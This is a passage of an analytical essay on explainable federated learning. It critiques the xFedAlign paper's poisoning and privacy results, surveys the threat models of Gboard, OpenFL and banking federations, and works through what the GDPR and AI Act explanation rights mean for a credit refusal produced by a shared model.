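xFedAlign, the system that Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, describe, tries to protect shared explanations from both adversaries. Its main purpose is to make clients' explanations more consistent.

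Each client trains a small surrogate to imitate the shared model on its own data. For each class, the client averages the surrogate's attributions and keeps only the highest scores. In the tests on handwritten digits from MNIST, each client kept 128 of the 784 pixel scores. The client then limits the overall size of this summary, rounds the scores, adds noise and sends the result to the server. The server takes the median of each score across the clients and sends the medians back.

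Clients then adjust their surrogates so that their explanations move closer to the medians. This step doesn't change the shared model, which the server still updates by averaging. Each client's summaries total about 2.9 kilobytes per round.

The adjustment reduced disagreement between clients' explanations by about 9% in one test. It barely changed how much the prediction depended on the highest-ranked pixels, so the explanations did not become noticeably less faithful. Still, Wasif and colleagues caution that consistent explanations may not reflect what causes the model's predictions. Explanations from a hospital with unusual patients might differ from the others for good reason.

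A test of resistance to poisoning used eight clients and the MNIST dataset. Malicious clients tried to make chosen pixels look important. On IID data, poisoning changed 12.2% of the top 128 features with xFedAlign and 23.1% with plain averaging. On non-IID data, it changed 16.3% and 23.3%, respectively.

The IID figures match the averages of the paper's results for five different shares of malicious clients, including zero:

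| Malicious clients | Top features changed, plain averaging | Top features changed, xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 38.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

xFedAlign therefore helped a great deal when 20% of clients were malicious, less at 30% and not at all at 40%. All the non-zero figures are whole numbers of features (1, 2, 27 or 49 out of 128). This would be a strange coincidence if they were averages over five runs, as the paper states, so they may come from a single comparison.

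The attackers may also have used different methods against the two systems. With xFedAlign, they altered the summaries they sent. Plain averaging has no summaries, so they would have had to influence the explanations through their training data. An attacker could use training data against xFedAlign too, and the median would not protect the shared model.

The evidence on privacy is weaker still. On IID data, a membership-inference attack was right 43.4% of the time with xFedAlign and 46.0% with plain averaging, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attack was close to chance even against systems that share no explanations, so there was almost no leak to reduce. On non-IID data, its accuracy was 46.3% with xFedAlign and 57.0% with plain averaging. Wasif and colleagues write that the attacker also saw the medians and, in the strongest version, explanations of individual records. But the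 attack they describe building uses only statistics of the model's predictions, such as confidence and loss, so neither test appears to have measured what sharing explanations reveals.

The noise does not settle the question either. Each summary's scores add up to at most 1, so one client can change the scores for a class by a distance of at most about 1.4. With $\delta = 0.00001$, the Gaussian mechanism would need noise of about 7.6 per score to protect a client's summary for one class at $\varepsilon = 0.9$, but the experiments used 0.1. Even noise of 0.1 should have obscured the scores, since 128 scores that add up to 1 average less than 0.008 each. Clients' explanations still agreed closely, which suggests that the experiments scaled the scores differently than the paper describes.

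xFedAlign also runs into the conflict between hiding and inspecting. The paper says that clients send their summaries through secure aggregation and that the server never sees an individual one. However, its algorithm has the server take a median over those individual summaries, which it could not calculate from their total. The paper describes no protocol for finding the median of hidden values.

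The server needs to see each client's summary to take the median, but this also lets it study each client's explanations. With ordinary secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so it has to use the average, which a malicious client can distort much more easily. The poisoning tests used the median, so they don't measure how well a version with ordinary secure aggregation would resist an attack.

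A protocol for hidden medians could close this gap with moderate overhead. For MNIST, it would need 7,840 medians, one for each of 784 pixels in each of ten classes. Doing the same for the model would take about 1.2 million medians, one for each weight. The summaries could therefore be a good place to start if the federation can find servers that will not collude. A malicious client could still poison the shared model, because the server would keep averaging the model updates.

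## Which adversaries do real deployments assume, and who is owed an explanation?

Operators of federated systems write mostly about whether clients can trust the server. Some ask clients to trust it, others try to protect clients even if it breaks the protocol, and few consider clients that poison the model. Operators say little about explanations, although the law may require someone to explain a decision that a federated model produced.

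### Google's keyboard

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model behind Google's move to trusted hardware. It lists those who might misuse a phone's data: the data scientists who write the analyses, the engineers who write and run the server's software, and the company that owns the data centre. One adversary may hold several of these roles. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the operator may try to observe the processing, or interfere with it, to learn about an individual. Google therefore designs against a malicious server as well as an honest-but-curious one.

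Such an operator could run the same analysis many times and average out the noise, or run it with and without one phone's data and subtract the results. To prevent this, each phone ties its encrypted upload to a policy that names the programs allowed to read it. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs and keeps track of what they have released.

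Daly and colleagues show how this works after a crash. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round 200 model a second time with fresh noise, and the operator could compare the two versions.

Phones also check that the policy appears in a public log, so the operator can't secretly give one phone a different policy from everyone else. (The attack by Pasquini and colleagues relied on a similar trick, with models instead of policies.)

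The design still depends on the chip maker, which Cheu and colleagues assume does not collude with the operator. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical tampering, flaws in the processor, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of a computation or the length of an encrypted message.

At first, Google used the hardware mainly for statistics, such as finding words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) still called model training a promising frontier. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues had used the system to train production models for Gboard.

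The old system needed phones to be available at the right moment. In 38 days, it trained a Japanese language model on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Because it has every upload before training starts, it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight times in the old system.

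This reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing model on typing speed with a third of the privacy budget. Google measures this budget in zCDP, a form of differential privacy that is easy to add up over many rounds, and it fell from 0.641 to 0.215. With $\delta = 0.00001$, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.1 for the existing model and 3.4 for the new one. At 3.4, an attacker that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most about 29% of members. At 6.1, that limit rises to almost all members.

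In 2024, Daly and colleagues suggested that the approach could extend to large language models. The largest model trained this way by September 2026 had 10 million parameters.

Eichner and colleagues do not list phones that try to corrupt the model among their adversaries, but the new design makes such attacks harder. Phones no longer compute updates, so a malicious phone can falsify only its data, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that attacks using false data require far more clients than attacks that alter updates. Differential privacy also limits how much any single phone can change the model. Neither protection would stop someone who controlled a very large number of phones.

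The keyboard system doesn't send explanations anywhere. Since the hardware can run any published program, Google could in principle use it to average attributions over many phones and release the average with noise added. Cheu and colleagues' system already does something similar with text. A language model inside the hardware summarises each upload, and the system releases only noisy totals. Its privacy guarantee covers one upload at a time, so it could be up to ten times weaker for a phone that sends ten.

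### Apple, Meta and hospitals

Apple's users have to rely more on the company's honesty. Its system has helped train models for Siri and the QuickType keyboard. According to Eichner and colleagues, who work for a competitor, the system encrypts messages with keys that last for one round, combines the messages in memory and applies differential privacy. But Apple had not published the code for either the phones or the server, so outsiders could not check this.

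In Meta's system, each phone computes its own gradients, and trusted hardware on the server combines them. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which covers statistics rather than model training, describes how each phone checks the server before sending anything. The phone compares a fingerprint of the server's program with the one published alongside the source code, and refuses to send data if they differ.

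Hospitals could use trusted hardware on the client side too. Daly and colleagues describe OpenFL, an Intel system designed to run the training program in a sealed-off area of each client's processor. The server can then check which program produced an update before accepting it. A hospital can't alter its update but can still train on false records.

OpenFL's designers also wanted to protect the model from being copied. If a hospital has no readable copy, its doctors cannot compute a heatmap or an attribution themselves, so the sealed program would have to supply one.

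### Banks

Financial federations have published more trials than working systems. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reports that the shared model was twice as effective at finding known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

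In the project's announced design, the banks keep their data and send what their models have learned to a server that Swift manages, according to Finextra. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* lists secure aggregation among the components. Secure aggregation would protect the banks from a curious Swift but also stop Swift from comparing their updates to find a poisoned one.

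*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of five banks, each with 200,000 transactions and a different mix of fraud. The team came from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo. Every transaction was artificial, although Daly and colleagues cite the work as a system trained on banks' financial data. Models trained at one bank had an average F1 score of 0.643, compared with 0.903 for the federated model and 0.925 for a model trained on the pooled data.

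The study assumed that every participant was honest, did not test poisoning and left secure aggregation for later work. It did test differential privacy for individual transactions. After 100 rounds, the F1 score was 0.920 without differential privacy, 0.879 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 0.791 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Because the guarantee applies to each transaction, a customer with many transactions would have weaker protection than these $\varepsilon$ values suggest.

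Roth and colleagues also computed Shapley-based attributions. Location mattered most for the type of fraud they had defined by location, and account age and payment amount mattered most for another type. This is unusually good evidence that attributions are accurate, because the researchers wrote the rules that generated the fraud and knew what the model should rely on. But it does not show that the attributions would stay accurate if one of the banks tried to falsify them.

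| System | Who must be trusted | What is hidden | What limits poisoning | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, since 2026 | The chip maker | Each phone's data, from Google | Phones can't alter updates, and each has limited influence | None shared |
| OpenFL with trusted hardware | The chip maker | Records, from the server, and the model, from clients | The server checks each client's program | The sealed program would have to supply them |
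| Swift's design | Swift, to combine updates correctly | Each bank's update, from Swift | Secure aggregation rules out comparing updates | None announced |
| Roth and colleagues' simulation | Every participant | Transactions, from other banks | Not tested | Attributions for the shared model |

### The right to an explanation

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person contest the decision, state their case and demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (full judgment on BAILII, an online law library).

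A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it had calculated her score and argued that the rest was a trade secret. What it did tell her also appeared to be false, because it indicated that her credit was very good when the actual assessment had been the opposite.

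An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores that the same calculation produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a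 counterfactual explanation in machine learning.

The Court drew partly on guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines advise companies to find simple ways to explain the reasons for a decision, with real examples, but don't necessarily require them to disclose the whole algorithm. The Swedish regulator's view of the heart-failure pilot suggests that a bank can't assume the updates it sends fall outside data protection law just because it keeps its customers' records in-house.

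If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling thus deals with both problems that adversaries create. An authority or court can examine material that would be unsafe to give to the customer. And since the explanation must describe what the company actually did, a plausible but false one breaks the law. However, the customer usually can't tell whether an explanation is true and may need the authority to check.

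The company that calculates a score may owe the explanation even if another company makes the final decision. In the earlier SCHUFA ruling, as the law firm Arthur Cox describes it, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### The AI Act's uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation even when a human makes the final decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud.

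It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cobalt, another law firm, reports that the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows none for Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, as do the rules that require developers to give users the information they need to explain these systems.

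Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so the article does not yet apply to any. The GDPR right does not depend on either date, but it covers only automated decisions. The uncertainty therefore matters most to applicants whose loan a human officer refused on a model's advice.

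### One refused loan

Suppose banks A, B and C train a credit model together by federated averaging, and each has a copy. The model gives an applicant 20 points for every 1,000 euros of monthly income, subtracts 15 for each payment missed in the past year, and adds 2 for each year at the current address. It approves anyone with at least 50 points. Someone who earns 3,000 euros a month, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for five years applies to bank A. The score is 60 − 30 + 10 = 40, so A refuses the loan automatically.

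The applicant needs to know which facts counted and what would have changed the result. A can write that it used income, missed payments and years at the address, and that the applicant would have qualified with one missed payment (55 points) or an income of 3,500 euros (50 points). The Court suggested that an explanation like this could be enough. The letter doesn't use any other customer's record. Applicants who pooled many letters could work out parts of the model, but A cannot refuse to explain just by calling the model a trade secret.

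Attributions would be less reliable for the letter because they depend on whom A compares the applicant with. Suppose A's customers average 3,000 euros in earnings, 0.5 missed payments and six years at their address, while B's average 2,000 euros, 1.5 missed payments and five years.

| Feature | Attribution with A's customers as reference | With B's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | +20 |
| Missed payments | −22.5 | −7.5 |
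| Years at address | −2 | 0 |
| Baseline score | 64.5 | 27.5 |

Both columns add up to 40. The first shows missed payments as the main reason for a low score, while the second shows an applicant who did better than average. A bank with something to hide could pick the comparison that suits it, so the applicant has to allow for the possibility that bank A is malicious.

Bank A needs the full details, which it can compute from its own copy of the model. Its main worry is that a malicious B or C may have poisoned the model to make A turn away good customers. A can change the number of missed payments and run the model again to confirm that they affect the score, but this doesn't show that 15 points is a reasonable penalty. To test that, A could check how often its own past customers with missed payments failed to repay their loans.

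The other banks don't need to see anything about this applicant. If A sent B the attributions in the first column and B knew A's averages, B could reconstruct the applicant's record. B could do this without breaking the protocol, so A should treat B as honest-but-curious. B and C may still want to know whether the model works properly at A. Sharing the total number of refusals for each main reason could help, although competitors would still learn something about A's customers.

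An auditor has to check whether A's letter is true, and federation makes this easier. B and C have the same model, so the auditor can ask B for a copy, enter the data that the applicant confirms, and see whether the score is 40. This works only if A and B are not colluding and the banks have kept the version that A used at the time, since the model changes with every round of training.

Matching copies don't rule out poisoning, because all three banks would have the same poisoned model. To find out who was responsible, the auditor would need the banks' individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If the auditor is a data protection authority, it can demand all the personal data it needs for its investigation, but an auditor hired by the banks sees only what they agree to show. A hired auditor may be curious, so A should limit the number of customer records it hands over.

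| Party | What it needs to see | Whom it must guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The data used and what would have changed the result | A malicious bank A that gives a false reason |
| Bank A | The full explanation and its own repayment records | Malicious banks B and C that poison the model, and curious recipients of its explanations |
| Banks B and C | Totals that show how the model performs at A | A malicious bank A that poisons the model or misreports the totals |
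| Auditor | The model version, the applicant's data and, to trace poisoning, individual updates | Malicious banks that supply false evidence |

The duties change if a joint company runs the model and sends A only the score. If A draws strongly on that score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the joint company has made an automated decision and owes the applicant an explanation. The company would also receive every applicant's record, so the banks would have to trust it with more than they would trust a server that only combines updates.

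Vertical federation makes the explanation harder to provide. If a fintech company supplies some of the features and the bank sees only one combined score for them, the bank can't give the applicant the details that the Court requires. The company could explain its own features directly to the applicant.
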